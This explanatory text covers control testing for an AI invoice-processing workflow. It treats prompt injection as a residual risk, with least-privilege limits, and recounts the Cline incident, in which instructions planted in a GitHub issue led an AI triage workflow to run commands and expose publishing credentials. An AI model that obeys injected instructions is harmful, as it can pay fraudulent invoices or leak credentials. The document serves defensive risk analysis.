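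Suppose the search for duplicates flags 140 of the 2,300 invoices, mostly monthly bills for the same amount, and staff find that all 140 are legitimate. The company can then be fairly sure that it paid no exact duplicates that week. If staff instead checked a random sample of 300 invoices and found nothing wrong, the conclusion would be weaker, because up to 21 of the rest could still be bad at the 95 percent confidence level.

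Whatever the look-back finds, the test still counts as failed. Finding no duplicate payments does not show that the control worked, because it is possible that no supplier sent a duplicate invoice that week. The PCAOB says that auditors cannot infer a control's effectiveness from the absence of errors and have to test the control directly. The company can use the look-back to find out whether it has money to recover and suppliers to contact.

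### From exception to deficiency

One exception does not always mean a deficiency. For example, a misread amount in the reference set can fall within the limit the company set in advance. But the duplicate check is ordinary software that failed reproducibly, so one failure is enough to show a deficiency. In the PCAOB's view, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than that it is.

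Under Principle 17 of its framework, COSO asks companies to evaluate each deficiency for severity, root cause and scope, and to tell the people responsible for correcting it. For generative AI, it counts safety and reliability failures as possible deficiencies, including invented statements in regulated disclosures, biased outcomes, privacy leaks and susceptibility to prompt injection.

Under the PCAOB's standard, a deficiency's severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error in the accounts, and on how large that error could be. Because severity doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred, a look-back that finds no errors doesn't make the deficiency less severe.

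Suppose suppliers send 1 percent of their invoices twice and the average invoice is 1,200 euros. Suppose also that an accounting error of 500,000 euros or more is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Over a year, the faulty check could let through 1,200 duplicates worth 1.44 million euros. The fault would be a material weakness unless another control caught the duplicates.

| Judgement | Meaning | Example | Whom the external auditor tells in writing |
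|---|---|---|---|
| Exception only | The control is still effective | One misread amount, within the limit | Nobody |
| Deficiency | Staff can't prevent or detect errors in time | Duplicates get through, but another control finds them within a month | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | The same fault, and the approval step was also off for eleven days | Management and the audit committee |
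| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material error goes undetected | Duplicates get through and nothing else finds them | Management and the audit committee |

These categories apply to the accounts of companies listed in the United States. Other companies can use the scale, but they need their own measure for harm that doesn't affect the accounts, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details. The PCAOB warns that several deficiencies that affect the same account may together be a material weakness even if each is minor, so the company should evaluate the duplicate fault together with any open findings on split orders or currencies.

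When a deficiency has material impact, COSO recommends giving the company's governing bodies an action plan and a timeline. It also recommends a remediation log with the issue, the root cause, the corrective action and the results of follow-up tests. For the duplicate fault, the log would include the 9 October edit and the gap in the trigger list, with links to the retest and the look-back. If the entry were only "rule corrected", the next engineer could make the same mistake.

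### Compensating controls and accepted risks

A compensating control reduces the harm when another control fails. The company already compares its payments with suppliers' monthly statements, which would reveal most duplicates within a month. At most about 100 duplicates, worth 120,000 euros in total, would then be outstanding at any time, well below the 500,000-euro threshold. The PCAOB gives credit for such a control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error.

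The company should therefore test the comparison too, by adding a duplicate payment to a test supplier's statement. It should also check whether the comparison shares a fault with the output check. If both use the same rule for invoice numbers, they will miss the same duplicates. The comparison also can't catch duplicate payments to suppliers who never send statements.

If a repair would take months or cost more than the likely loss, the company may accept the weakness for now. Suppose the input filter can't yet find hidden text in photographed invoices, which make up 2 percent of all invoices, or 200 a month. The finance director might accept this risk until 31 January 2027, provided the workflow pays no photographed invoice above 500 euros without approval. That limits the possible loss to 100,000 euros a month, even if every photographed invoice were fraudulent.

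The person whose budget bears the loss should accept the risk, not the engineer who would otherwise have to do the repair. The acceptance should end early if something it relied on changes, such as the model, the limit or the share of photographs. On the expiry date, the workflow should start sending all photographs to employees unless someone signs again. Without this default, an acceptance can stay in force for years because nobody looks at it.

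### Weaknesses that no repair removes

The company can completely correct a rule about hyphens, but not a model's susceptibility to injected instructions, because the model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls prompt injection a residual risk and advises caution about products that claim to stop it.

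OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. Better filters offer limited help because they usually miss well-developed attacks, which are as hard to recognise as lies. One such attack on ChatGPT, hidden in a plausible work email, succeeded half the time in testing. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive that employee, so ordinary software limits how much the employee can refund.

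David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. The company would never let a supplier change its own bank account without verification, read other suppliers' orders, or decide that its own invoice matches the order, so the model shouldn't be able to do any of these things while it reads that supplier's email.

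The last of the three is a gap in the invoice workflow, which three of the nine successful injections in the company's probes exploited. The company can have ordinary software compare the invoice amount with the purchase order before each payment. If the software reads both from records the model can't alter, an injected instruction could no longer get an overcharge paid by making the model declare a match, though it might still delay an invoice or put a false remark on the approval screen.

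The injection finding stays open in the remediation log, with an accepted rate of successful injections, an expiry date and a list of the software controls that limit the damage. The company tracks the rate over time and allows no failures in those controls. David C concludes that if the company can't limit the damage to a tolerable level, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

### The Cline incident

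*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account of an attack that began with an AI workflow. Cline makes an AI coding assistant, and it added the workflow on 21 December 2025 to sort the bug reports and requests that users post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with an account could plant instructions in a post, and the model that read it could run commands on the machine it was working on. The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the process that releases new versions, which gave an attacker a path to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

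Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a service that distributes software packages. Staff believed they had finished because a management page showed no active credentials. On 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed an unrelated program. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

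A weekly injection probe could have found the weakness in December by posting a report with a harmless planted command and checking whether the command ran. Rizwan doesn't say how often such an instruction worked, so a single probe might have missed the weakness. Finding it earlier might not have helped, though, since Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days. A failed test needs someone who must respond to it by a deadline. Cline has since begun to set up a formal process for reports like Khan's.

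A test of the workflow's permissions would probably have passed, because the workflow couldn't change the code. To find the path through the shared files, a tester would have had to start from the publishing credentials and list everything that could reach them.

The most useful and easiest test would have been to try the old npm credential after replacing it and check that it was refused. On 9 February, eight days before the misuse, the old credential would still have worked. Rizwan reports that Cline now tests replaced credentials this way instead of relying on a management page.

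Cline reviewed every release on all four of its distribution channels from 21 December, when the weakness appeared, to 17 February. For npm, staff compared each published file with the source code. They found no unauthorised version besides the one from 17 February. Rizwan rates the actual harm to users as low because the added program was harmless, but says the company is treating the exposure of its credentials as serious.
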